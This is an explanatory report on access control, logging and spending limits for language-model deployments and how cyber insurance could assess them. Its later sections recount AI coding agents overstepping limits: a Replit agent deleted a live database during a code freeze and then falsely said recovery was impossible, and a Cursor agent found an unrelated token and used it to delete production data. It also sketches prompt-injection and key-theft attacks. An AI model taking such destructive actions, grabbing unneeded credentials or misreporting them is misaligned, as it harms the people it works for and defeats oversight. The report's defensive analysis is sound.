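# Access control, logging and alerting for language models in organisations, and how cyber-insurance checklists could cover them

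## How organisations use language models and where insurance comes in

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply, such as an answer, a summary, code, or an instruction to another program. Companies and public bodies use language models to draft letters, search their own files, answer customers and write software. An organisation that does so is a deployer, whether it built the model or, far more often, pays a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic to use one. Every deployer has to decide who may use the model and what the model may access (access control), what to record (logging), and whom to tell when something goes wrong (alerting). Cyber insurers pay for certain losses from computer incidents, so they have an interest in how well deployers do this work.

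How many organisations this concerns depends on who does the counting. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, found in June 2026 that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI of some kind, up from about 12% in late 2023. Among those with 250 or more employees the share was 49%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 17% to 20% for American businesses of all sizes between December 2025 and May 2026. From later releases of the same survey, Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated an average of 40.7% for firms with 250 or more staff, up to early October. The consultancy McKinsey reports nearly nine in ten. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, points out that over a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, whereas the Census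 sample represents American business as a whole. (Benaich is an investor, but the comparison rests on published survey methods.)

All these figures cover AI in general, and only 18% of the UK businesses in the ONS survey used large language models specifically. In comparison, 55% of British employees told the ONS that they used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses used AI. The figures are only loosely comparable because the employee figure includes study, but the ONS suggests that some staff adopt AI tools on their own. When they do, the employer has not issued the account and cannot see what they enter into it.

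### Five forms of deployment

After an incident, it matters a great deal who holds the deployment's credentials (the passwords, keys and accounts that give access to the model) and who holds its logs.

With a chat subscription for staff, the deployer buys seats, employees sign in with work accounts, and the provider stores the conversations on its servers. The deployer can usually access them, on the provider's terms. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* covers this access for ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for larger organisations. (An API lets one program use another.) OpenAI keeps the compliance logs for 30 days, so a deployer that wants to keep them longer must download them continuously and store them itself. Only the owner of the firm's workspace can grant permission to read conversation messages, but an ordinary administrator can grant access to the sign-in logs. The export includes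 even chats that employees have locked with a PIN. According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic's feed of account activity goes back six years, and the company keeps business chats for the period the deployer chooses, unless the user deletes them first.

An AI feature inside office software, such as Microsoft's Copilot in Word and Outlook, works under the employee's existing account. If the deployer has auditing switched on, Microsoft automatically records the user, the time, the application and the files that Copilot opened, with any sensitivity labels on them. The record also flags any file that a policy blocked and any suspected prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in content that a model reads and then follows. It contains identifiers for the messages but not their text, which is mostly stored in a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox. Microsoft's *Apply retention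 policies to Copilot prompts and responses* warns that an existing retention policy does not cover this folder until an administrator adds it.

A deployer can also write its own application that sends each prompt to a provider's model over an API. The application identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that gives it access to the service and bills its use to the deployer. The application's users don't sign in to the provider, so the provider sees only the key unless the application also passes along a name. Providers keep copies of the traffic for their own purposes. To catch misuse, OpenAI by default keeps logs that may include prompts and responses for up to 30 days, but it leaves out the content for customers it has approved for "zero data retention". OpenAI also offers audit logs for its API, which record changes to users, keys and settings but not prompts or responses.

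Anthropic's retention period is less clear. Its help page *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says that it deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, while its platform documentation describes no default retention of conversations except for its newest models, for which it requires 30 days. A deployer to whom the difference matters would benefit from having the retention period specified in its contract. Even under a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic may keep exchanges for up to two years if its safety systems flag them. These rules are also changing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system that OpenAI began testing in August, which looks for patterns of misuse across related requests while OpenAI keeps no customer content.

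A self-hosted model runs on servers that the deployer owns or rents. The deployer issues every credential and keeps every log, and no model provider has a copy. This is attractive for confidential work, but anything the deployer fails to record is lost, and no provider monitors the traffic for misuse. As a middle option, a deployer can use a commercial model through a cloud company. When Anthropic's model Claude runs on Amazon's or Google's cloud, data covered by the 30-day rule stays in the cloud company's environment.

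The last form is the agent, a language model that carries out tasks by using software tools. Each action starts as a tool call, a request by the model to run an outside function such as a search, a database query or a payment. An agent needs credentials for every system it accesses. It may use the employee's or have its own account, which security staff call a non-human identity. Reconstructing a single task can take records from three organisations, because the logs are stored in different places. Anthropic's tools for running commands and editing files work in the deployer's environment, so the traces of what they did are on the deployer's machines. If the agent runs on Anthropic's servers, the transcript stays there until the deployer deletes it, but a deployer that hosts the agent stores the transcript itself. OpenAI warns that data an agent sends to another company's tool server is subject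 to that company's retention rules.

### The path of one request

From here on, this report uses an invented firm as its example. The firm has 400 staff and about 10,000 model interactions a day, or 25 per employee, though software agents account for many of them. Staff have a chat assistant. A second assistant, which the firm built on a provider's API, answers questions from company documents. Developers use a coding agent that edits and tests the firm's software. The firm's cyber insurance policy is due for renewal. If its only logs were copies that a provider deleted after 30 days, at renewal the firm could review only about 300,000 of the year's roughly 3.65 million interactions.

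Suppose an employee asks the document assistant what notice period a supplier's contract requires, and tells it to put the deadline in a shared calendar. The request first reaches a gateway, a server through which all the firm's model traffic passes. The gateway checks who is asking and sends the request on. In the next step, called retrieval, a search program finds the relevant pages of the contract in the document store and adds them to the prompt. The model receives the firm's standing instructions, the question and the contract pages as one long text. It cannot write to the calendar itself, so it produces a tool call with a date and a title for the entry. Ordinary software reads the tool call, runs it with some credential, and returns the outcome to the model as more text. The model then writes its reply to the employee. An agent on a longer task repeats the cycle of tool call and result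 dozens or hundreds of times.

| Step | What can refuse access | What a record can hold | What can raise an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | A check on the user, the choice of model or the budget | User, time, application, question | A login from an unusual place, or a jump in volume |
| Retrieval | The document store's own permissions | Search terms and the files found | One user drawing on many sensitive files |
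| Model | A filter on the prompt or the response | The full prompt, the response, the model's version | A flag for prompt injection or personal data |
| Tool call | The tool's permissions, or a person who must approve the action | The tool, its inputs, the credential, the outcome | An action new to this agent, or a run of failures |
| Reply | A filter on the final text | What the employee saw | A complaint from the employee |

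A model may also refuse a request because of its training. Such refusals are useful, but a well-placed hidden instruction can get around them. Account permissions apply whatever text the model produces, so a model cannot delete calendar entries through an account that lacks permission to delete them.

The firm can put a control at all five steps only because it built the document assistant. With its chat subscription, the employee's browser connects directly to the provider unless the firm installs a gateway. Inside office software, the vendor runs the retrieval and decides what to record about it. In each case, a deployer would like a full interaction record: who asked, the prompt, the context that retrieval added, the response and any tool calls.

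### What can go wrong

Losses from using language models fall into five kinds: leaked data, stolen usage, harmful actions by an agent, wrong answers that someone relied on, and outages at the provider. For insurance purposes, it helps to ask whether each loss involved an intruder.

Stolen usage, known as LLMjacking, always involves an intruder, who obtains a credential, often an API key, and runs a model at the deployer's expense. A wrong answer can cause losses without an intruder. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) mentions the fines on law firms that cited court cases an AI system had made up.

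An outage at the model provider, whether caused by an attack or a faulty software update, stops the deployer's work but leaves its systems untouched. Insurers worry less about one firm stopping than about accumulation risk, where a single cause leads to losses at many policyholders at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of deployments that depend on just three model providers at over 80%. Several of the report's authors work for insurers, brokers or a company that specialises in underwriting AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, though sellers of insurance would not want to find such high concentration.

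Using language models can lead to leaked data or harmful actions. An employee might paste a client list into a personal chat account. A document assistant might fetch a salary file because somebody set the folder's permissions too loosely years ago, or an outsider with a stolen password might ask it for the same file. Coding agents have deleted company databases using permissions their owners had given them.

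Prompt injection lets an outsider cause a loss without breaking in. The outsider hides an instruction in an email, and the firm's agent reads it in the course of its work and sends off a file. The agent uses its own valid credentials, so a log of failed logins would not record the attack. This matters because cyber insurance developed around hostile acts such as ransomware and data theft, and policies often tie payment to unauthorised access or a failure of security. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, notes that a typical policy also covers losses from human error. An agent's own mistake does not fit easily into either category, because no intruder took part and the only human error may have been to grant the agent a permission months before.

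### How cyber insurance works

A cyber policy is a contract, usually for a year, under which an insurer pays for specified losses from computer incidents in return for a premium. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as lost income and the costs of investigating a breach and restoring data. Third-party cover, or liability cover, pays for claims that others bring against the policyholder and the legal costs of answering them. Trout and colleagues make the same distinction for agents. If the example firm's coding agent wipes the firm's own database, the loss is first-party, but it is third-party if the database belonged to a customer who then sues.

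To buy the policy, the firm fills in a proposal form (also called an application form) with questions about its business, the data it holds and its security measures. An underwriter, who decides which risks the insurer takes on, uses the answers to accept or decline the firm and to set the price. The policy has a limit, the most the insurer will pay, and often has sublimits, lower caps for particular kinds of loss. Say the firm has a limit of $5 million and a sublimit of $250,000 for outages at suppliers. If its model provider goes down and the firm loses $900,000, the insurer pays at most $250,000.

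An exclusion removes a kind of loss from cover. An endorsement is an addition to the policy that changes what it covers, for example by adding cover for a new kind of fraud or introducing an exclusion. A buyer who reads only the main wording can miss these changes. At renewal, the year's contract ends and the parties agree a new one. The insurer can ask new questions, change the price and attach new endorsements, so if a firm has started using a coding agent since last year, its insurer is most likely to raise it then.

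According to EconoFact, cyber and general liability policies already cover many of the risks that come with AI. Insurers call this cover silent when the policy neither includes nor excludes AI losses by name. Trout and colleagues believe that most of the insurance industry's exposure to agents is silent and unpriced, although some insurers have begun to write AI exclusions. They also cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The gap between the two figures is weaker evidence of complacency than it looks, because the questions were different and a firm with no agents to govern may still manage its chat subscription well. But an underwriter whose proposal form has no question about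 AI would have no way of knowing whether an applicant uses agents or only a chat subscription.

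## Controlling who can use the model

People and programs get access to a model in different ways. An employee signs in to the chat assistant, and the firm can ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. A program can't respond to that kind of check, so it usually identifies itself with an API key. In most of the thefts described below, the thief had a key and didn't need a password.

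### How a person gets access

Single sign-on lets employees use one work account for many services. The firm keeps the accounts with an identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra. When an employee opens the chat assistant, it redirects the browser to the identity provider, which checks the password and sends back a digitally signed message with the employee's name and groups. The assistant checks the signature and opens a session without handling the password. The firm also has to switch off other ways of signing in. Otherwise an employee could register with an email address and a separate password, and that account would stay open after the firm closed the work account.

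Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone or a touch on a hardware key. It keeps out someone who has bought or guessed a password. It is less effective against someone who lures the employee to a fake sign-in page and enters the code on the real one, or who steals the browser's open session after sign-in. Hardware keys resist fake pages because they respond only to the genuine site's address.

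Roles determine what people can do after they log in. Most of the example firm's 400 staff only need to chat with the model. A few developers need to create credentials for applications, two or three administrators manage users and spending limits, and a reviewer reads the logs but cannot change settings. If one person held all these roles, an attacker who took over their account could create credentials, raise the spending limit and switch off logging.

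When an employee leaves, the firm disables the work account and the next sign-in fails. An open session may last for hours or days unless the service closes it. API keys are a bigger problem because they work without a sign-in. A developer who copied one to a personal laptop can keep using it at the firm's expense, so the firm has to replace every key that the departing employee could read. Replacing keys is much easier if few people can read them.

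### How a program gets access

The example firm's document assistant calls a provider's model thousands of times a day. In the simplest arrangement, a developer creates an API key on the provider's website and stores it in the assistant's settings, and the assistant attaches it to every request. Aembit's *Securing your applications' access to LLM APIs* points out that such keys often stay valid until someone revokes them, and that the provider cannot tell which program or person is using one. (Aembit sells a product that replaces stored keys.) If someone steals the key, their requests therefore look much like the assistant's own.

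With a gateway, the application never has the provider's key. It sends each request to the gateway with its own credential. The gateway checks that the credential is valid, that the application may use the requested model, and that it has budget left. The gateway then logs the request, attaches the provider's key and forwards the request to the provider. A stolen credential works only at the gateway, which the firm can close to connections from outside its network. The firm can also revoke that credential without interrupting its other applications.

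In *Splunking the LLM Gateways. Search Head Meets Prompt Head*, Soto recommends gateways because one server can enforce sign-in, access rules, rate limits and cost controls, and log everything. Soto works for Splunk, which sells software for analysing those logs. But if the gateway fails, every application stops, and an intruder who takes it over gets the provider's key and can read all the prompts. A gateway also can't control or log requests that bypass it, which can happen if an application still has its old key or a developer can create a new one on the provider's website.

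### How thieves get and sell access

In May 2024, the security company Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" for using stolen credentials to run language models on someone else's account. Many keys leak because developers put them where outsiders can read them, such as in public code. In *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026), a customer of Google's Gemini model service describes a key that ended up in code sent to visitors' browsers. The project had been idle for five months when, on April 28, 2026, someone used the key to run up about $6,000 in charges in roughly 40 minutes, before Google's automated systems suspended the project.

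Some keys became dangerous after their owners had published them. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026) describes a $14,000 bill at a family tyre shop in Brazil. It explains that the shop's key was for Google Maps, and that Google had for years told developers to put Maps keys in public web pages. Once someone enabled Gemini in the same project, the key worked for Gemini too. *Dev stunned by 82k Gemini API key bill after theft* reports that researchers at Truffle Security scanned millions of websites and found 2,863 live Google keys that also worked for Gemini. Truffle sells tools for finding leaked keys, but its figure is a count of working keys rather than a survey result. Google set a deadline of June 19, 2026 for owners to restrict such keys, nine days after the thefts from the tyre shop.

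A self-hosted model may not require a key, so attackers can use it without stealing one. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a resale business that looked for model servers whose owners had left them open to the internet. Some programs scanned for the servers, and others tested which models they offered and how well they worked, usually two to eight hours after a server appeared in public scan results. The business then used a website to sell access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price, and took payment by PayPal or cryptocurrency. Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection against such attacks.

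Decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day. These sessions show that scanning is constant, but they don't measure how many firms lost money. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign searching for servers that connect models to files and databases, apparently as a way into company networks.

Stolen access sells because the seller pays nothing for it. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) summarises a November report by Google's threat researchers, who found a service called Jet Night selling unlimited use for about $60 a month and believe that it runs on stolen keys. Besides people looking for a discount, buyers include people whom a provider has banned and users in countries under sanctions, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024). *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec,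 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums. The owner of such a key could have to explain the attacks as well as face a bill, since the provider's records would connect them to the owner's account.

### What it costs

Sources repeatedly cite one case, in which a bill rose from $180 a month to $82,000 in two days. IBM's *LLMjacking*, a podcast page, retells it without giving a source. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup* credits the news site The Register, which got the story from the victim's Reddit post. The poster, RatonVaquero, is one of three developers at a Mexican software firm. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* quotes the post, which gives the sum as $82,314.44. The charges date from February 11 and 12, 2026, and came mostly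 from generating images and text with Gemini 3 Pro.

All these versions depend on one person's account, and how the key got out is unknown. Other Reddit users suspected the same change to Google's keys that affected the tyre shop. Google billed the firm $82,314, and RatonVaquero reported that a Google representative had indicated the charges would probably stand, but the firm may not have paid the full amount. After the theft, the firm deleted the key and switched on two-factor sign-in everywhere, which protects the website where customers create keys but would not have stopped someone who already had one.

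The sum is believable because Google's researchers report larger ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts victims' fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to David, the report describes charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and some victims reached $1 million in total before anyone cut off the access. Sysdig had given $100,000 a day as a potential cost in 2024, and within two years victims were receiving such bills. Google sells security services as well as models, but it has little reason to advertise thefts from its own customers. Its figures are for the worst cases, and none of the reports gives a typical loss or the share of deployers that had one.

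### Limiting what a stolen key can do

Each of the usual precautions deals with part of the problem.

| Control | What it stops or limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each application, and for testing and live use | A thief with the test key cannot use the live application's budget, and the bill shows which key leaked | Theft of any one key |
| Rotation, or replacing keys on a schedule | Use of an old copy after the change | Anything the thief does before the change |
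| Short-lived credentials | Use of a copy after it expires | An intruder on the machine, who can request new ones |
| Address restrictions | Use from outside approved networks | Requests from a compromised machine inside |
| Rate limits | Very fast use | Steady use below the limit |
| Spending caps | A bill that grows for days | Charges up to the cap, and a little beyond it |

Separate keys only help if their permissions and budgets are separate too. Anthropic lets a customer tie a key to one workspace, a division of the account, and choose an expiry date when creating it. Rotating keys is worthwhile because it disables forgotten copies, but it is much too slow to stop LLMjacking. If the example firm replaces its keys every 90 days, a key stolen at a random moment will work for another 45 days on average, and the Mexican firm's thief needed only two days. Business Standard (2026) describes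 an attack in May, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, in which an intruder with a long-term cloud key made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

Workload identity federation, which both OpenAI and Anthropic offer, uses short-lived credentials so that a program does not need to store a provider's key. The cloud platform that runs the program issues it a signed token that identifies it. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* explains that the program presents this token to OpenAI, which checks the signature and compares the details with rules that the deployer has set. OpenAI then issues its own access token, which lasts an hour in the example. To get another, the program has to prove its identity again. A gateway can also use this method, so that it does not need to store a permanent key either.

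A carelessly written rule can accept any version of the code in a repository, including a developer's unfinished experiment. OpenAI advises exact matches, a separate account for each application, and no sharing between test and live systems. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) adds that the audit log records each request against the program's own account, which addresses Aembit's complaint that nobody can tell who is using a key. Old keys continue to work during the changeover, which is convenient, but a firm that never deletes them gains very little.

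Rate limits cap the number of requests per minute or per day. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a customer reports that someone used a stolen key to make over a billion requests in about a month. Google's rate limits blocked 99% of them, and the rest cost $6,909. Google's support staff told the customer that such use generally counts as "valid usage" unless a direct error by Google caused it. A rate limit high enough for a busy application also allows a thief to make many requests, particularly at night.

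A spending cap is the only control in the table that limits the bill directly, provided that it is a cap and not an alert. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes the two. An alert sends a notification and lets traffic continue, while a hard limit makes further requests fail. Customers have confused them before: in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that the monthly budget available at the time did not stop spending. (How to set alerts for unusual use is a subject for a later section.)

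Google introduced monthly caps for individual Gemini projects on March 16, 2026, a month after the Mexican case. In *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, Stephen and Babar (2026) warn of a delay of about ten minutes in enforcing the cap, during which the customer pays for any excess. The thief in the April case spent about $150 a minute. Suppose the example firm caps its document assistant at $3,000 a month and has used $1,800 when a thief starts spending at that rate. The thief uses up the remaining $1,200 in eight minutes and spends another $1,500 during the delay. The firm loses $2,700, compared with $216,000 if the theft went on for a whole day.

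The cap also stops the document assistant, which shares the budget. The firm must then either wait for the new month or lift the cap. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says that a lifted cap will not trigger again that month unless the customer also raises the amount, so the firm should replace the stolen key before lifting the cap. Each cap applies to one service in one project, so a firm with five projects needs at least five caps.

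Google also sets a ceiling for the whole billing account. Tech Dev Notes' *Billing* (2026), a copy of Google's documentation from June, lists a ceiling of $250 a month for the lowest paid tier. But Stephen and Babar explain that accounts move up a tier automatically as their usage and payment history grow, which raises the ceiling. The $6,000 and $14,000 bills both came after the March announcement. A deployer that wants a particular limit should set its own.

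### How often the controls are missing

IBM's yearly study of data breaches covers access controls for AI. IBM (2025) found that 13% of breached organisations had a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls. For 2026, the figures were 21% and 92%. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) explains that proper controls here means role-based access and multi-factor authentication on the models themselves. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that only 40% of all breached organisations used access controls on AI models and data.

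The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collects the data, and IBM, which sells identity and access products, pays for it. Ponemon recruits organisations that have had a breach and interviews people there who know about it. The 2026 edition draws on 3,558 interviews at 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) states that its sampling was not scientific, that a margin of error cannot be calculated, and that the sample probably leans towards organisations with more mature security. ComplexDiscovery reports the same limits for 2026. The 92% therefore can't be used to estimate how many deployers in general lack these controls.

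The 92% is also a percentage of a small group. Of 602 organisations, 21% is about 126, and only about ten of those had proper controls. The equivalent number in 2025 was two or three, so the fall from 97% to 92% in the share without proper controls reflects a difference of only a handful of organisations between two different samples.

The figures are some evidence that missing controls cause breaches, because 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper controls, whereas about 60% of the whole sample reported having none. But the two figures come from different questions, and people whose AI systems have just been breached have good reason to call their controls improper. IBM (2026) lists the most common causes of the AI breaches as compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). Better sign-in for staff would not have prevented all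 of those. Only 46% of the sample told Ponemon that they secured the non-human identities in their AI work, although the LLMjacking cases start with programs.

### Unapproved tools and personal accounts

None of these controls applies to what security staff call shadow AI, such as an employee pasting a client list into a personal chatbot account. The firm cannot require a second factor on that account or close it when the employee leaves, and the client list stays in the employee's chat history.

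In the IBM study, 43% of breached organisations had a security incident that involved shadow AI, up from 20% a year earlier. According to ComplexDiscovery, 49% of these incidents led to lost or compromised data, 42% disrupted operations, and about one in five ended in a fine from a regulator. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, against $4.99 million for all breaches. The sample differs each year, and some of the increase may come from firms that started looking for shadow AI, since organisations can report only the incidents they notice.

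A firm can look for unapproved AI use in four places. Network logs show which work computers connect to AI websites and how much data they send. Monitoring software in the browser can show what employees paste or upload. Sign-on logs list the outside services that staff have joined with a work account, and expense claims show monthly subscriptions. ComplexDiscovery recommends checking all four before writing a policy, since an acceptable-use memo does not identify who is using unapproved tools. Only 29% of the organisations in the 2026 study regularly audited for unapproved AI, down from 34%.

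If a firm only blocks the chatbot sites it has found, employees who still have work to finish can reach them from a phone on a mobile network. The firm's network logs and browser software won't record that use, and the firm may take the drop in traffic as a sign that the block worked. This argument is based on how networks work, not on a comparison of firms that block with firms that don't. It suggests that a firm should first give staff an approved tool that is good enough for their work, then block the others and link to the approved tool from the page staff see when a site is blocked.

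## Limiting what the model can read and do

An employee who signs in properly can still cause harm through a model that has access to too much. So after deciding who may use a model, a firm has to decide which documents the model may fetch for each person and which actions it may take. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the permissions its task needs. This is harder with a language model than with ordinary software, because nobody can list in advance every tool call the model might make.

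### Documents the user cannot open

The example firm's assistant needs a search index to answer questions from company documents. An indexing program reads every file in the document store, cuts the text into passages, and saves them in a form that a search program can compare with a question. The firm gives the indexing program an account with broad access because it has to read every file.

Suppose the store contains a salary file in a folder that only six people in HR can open. The indexing account can open it too, so the salaries go into the index. A salesperson then asks the assistant what senior developers earn. The search program finds the matching rows and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers with names and figures. All 400 staff can now get the salaries this way, because the document store only checked the permissions of the indexing account, not those of the person asking.

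To prevent this, the assistant has to check the salesperson's own permissions before any passage enters the prompt. It passes the salesperson's identity to the search program, which finds, say, the 20 best passages and checks the document store for which of them this person may open. If 12 come from the salary file, the program discards them and looks further down its list for replacements. Because the model never receives the salaries, it can't reveal them. Telling the model to keep salaries confidential would be much weaker, since the figures would already be in the prompt and a cleverly worded question might get them out.

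Checking every passage with the document store takes time. Copying the list of permitted groups into the index and filtering by that is faster, but the copy can be out of date. If the index copies permissions at midnight and HR removes a manager from the folder at 9 a.m., the manager can keep getting answers about salaries for another 15 hours. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other national cyber agencies co-wrote, warns of a similar problem in systems that check permissions only at startup, where an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision at any later request. A firm can filter on the copied list first and then check the few remaining passages with the store.

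A check at query time also reproduces any mistakes in the store's permissions. If somebody shared the salary folder with the whole firm years ago, the check will allow the salesperson to read it. Few people would have found the folder by browsing, but the assistant will retrieve its contents for anyone who asks about pay. An assistant that works under the employee's own account, as Microsoft's Copilot does, has the same weakness. Before indexing, the firm should look for sensitive folders that too many people can open, and leave out any that the assistant doesn't need.

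### Borrowed authority

The salary leak is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which a program misuses authority that it legitimately holds. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which gave the problem its name, describes a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. A user who had no permission to change that file told the compiler to save some output under its name. The compiler overwrote the billing records because the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, not the user's.

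Users can get around their own access limits by asking an agent with broader permissions to act for them. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an agent that installs security updates can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both. In another scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and can then change contracts and approve payments. The activity looks normal in the logs because a trusted agent carried it out, which delays detection.

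When an agent works for a particular employee, the firm can give it a credential with that employee's permissions or fewer. Agents that run on a schedule have no employee behind each request, so they need non-human identities. The agencies want every agent to have its own identity and keys, and want systems to refuse any agent missing from a central register. An account shared by five agents needs the permissions of all five and has the same drawbacks as a shared API key.

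A token's scope is the set of actions it permits. The example firm's document assistant needs a token that can create entries in one shared calendar. The assistant doesn't need to delete entries or read anyone's mail. The short-lived tokens that the previous section described for access to models also work for an agent's tools. Ideally, they expire when the job is finished.

Some permissions can't be narrowed much, but the firm can still set transaction limits. If an agent pays suppliers, the payment system could refuse any payment from it over $1,000, any total over $5,000 a day, and any account that the finance team has not approved. If forged invoices fool the agent, the firm loses at most $5,000 that day. The payment system has to track the total because the agent may miscount its own spending.

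### The rule of two

Permissions that are reasonable one at a time can be dangerous together. In 2025, Meta proposed the "rule of two", which says that an agent should have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, reading private data, and communicating externally or changing things. An attacker needs all three to steal a file through prompt injection, because the agent has to take in the attacker's instruction, read the file and send it out. If a task requires all three, a person should supervise the agent.

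| Agent | Untrusted input | Private data | Communicates or changes things | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent that reports on suppliers' news | Yes, web pages | No | Yes, it sends requests to websites | Passes |
| Payroll agent that updates salaries for HR | No, if only HR staff can send it text | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Document assistant that writes to a shared calendar | Yes, contracts written by suppliers | Yes | Yes | Fails |

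The document assistant can fail because a supplier wrote the contracts it reads. The supplier could have hidden an instruction in white text telling the assistant to copy a competitor's prices into the calendar entry. If the supplier can see the shared calendar, it can then read the prices. This risk is easy to overlook because the contracts are in the firm's own store. The firm could have the assistant propose the entry and let the employee save it, or limit the assistant to documents that the firm's own staff wrote.

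An agent that passes can still do harm. An attacker who only wants to destroy something can use an agent that takes untrusted input and can make changes, even if it can't read private data. Connecting agents can also undo the separation between them. If the research agent sends its reports to the payroll agent, text from a stranger's web page reaches an agent that can read and change salaries. Even without an attacker, the payroll agent could overwrite salaries by mistake.

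### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing what they want. Most of the details come from his posts and a later account by SaaStr. Nine days in, the project was under a code freeze, meaning that the agent was supposed to change nothing. SaaStr says the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. It also says that the agent got empty results from a database query, then ran commands that deleted the production database, which contained the live data. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

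The agent then falsely told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, so Lemkin is not the only source for it. In a post that NDTV reproduces, Masad called it "unacceptable" and promised a refund and an investigation.

The deletion was possible because the app had a single database for development and live use. SaaStr admits it had never imagined this. Replit began separating the two within days. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published app uses the production one. An agent that goes wrong during development should now damage only test data.

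PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies, lost its production database on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. Crane, the founder, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the deletion, when nobody at PocketOS knew whether the data was recoverable.

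Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting volumes. The agent sent Railway one request, and nine seconds later the volume and the backups stored on it were gone.

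The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that Railway deleted the volume immediately. In response to Crane's claim that every Railway token had full powers, Abdelwahab says customers could already create a token for a single project or environment, but admits that the easiest way to create one gave it too much access. Crane believed that all the recent backups were gone, but according to Abdelwahab, Railway also kept copies at another site and has since recovered all the data. Tom's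 Hardware also reported the recovery.

Crane and Railway agree on how the deletion happened, though both accounts are partisan because Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway had a product to defend. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, so a person who clicked the wrong button could undo the mistake. Deletion requests sent by programs had no such delay until Railway added one after the incident.

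When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. The reply supports the claim that the agent had been given rules against destructive actions, but it's poor evidence of why the agent broke them. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the conversation so far, and can be as wrong as the Replit agent was about recovery. An investigator would need the log of tool calls, which the next section covers, to establish what happened.

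PocketOS had a separate test environment, but the same token also worked in production. Separate environments need separate credentials, and the production credentials should not be on a machine where an agent works. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another agent that looked for spare tokens, searching settings files after it hit a sign-in error. It also describes an agent that attempted changes to a production database. Both examples come from the company's internal incident log.

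### Instructions and enforced limits

Both agents had instructions that, if followed, would have prevented the deletions. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, argue that an instruction is not a control boundary unless something technical enforces it, such as a rule in a cloud account that refuses deletion requests. They treat human review as partial evidence of a boundary, and a prompt or written policy alone as insufficient. Both incidents get the lowest score on their scale for control boundaries, which a later section explains.

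An instruction such as "do not touch production" makes some tool calls less likely, but usually nothing compares a finished tool call with the instruction before the call runs. The account's permissions, as in the earlier calendar example, still apply at that stage. Crane makes the same point: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." (A system prompt contains an agent's standing instructions.)

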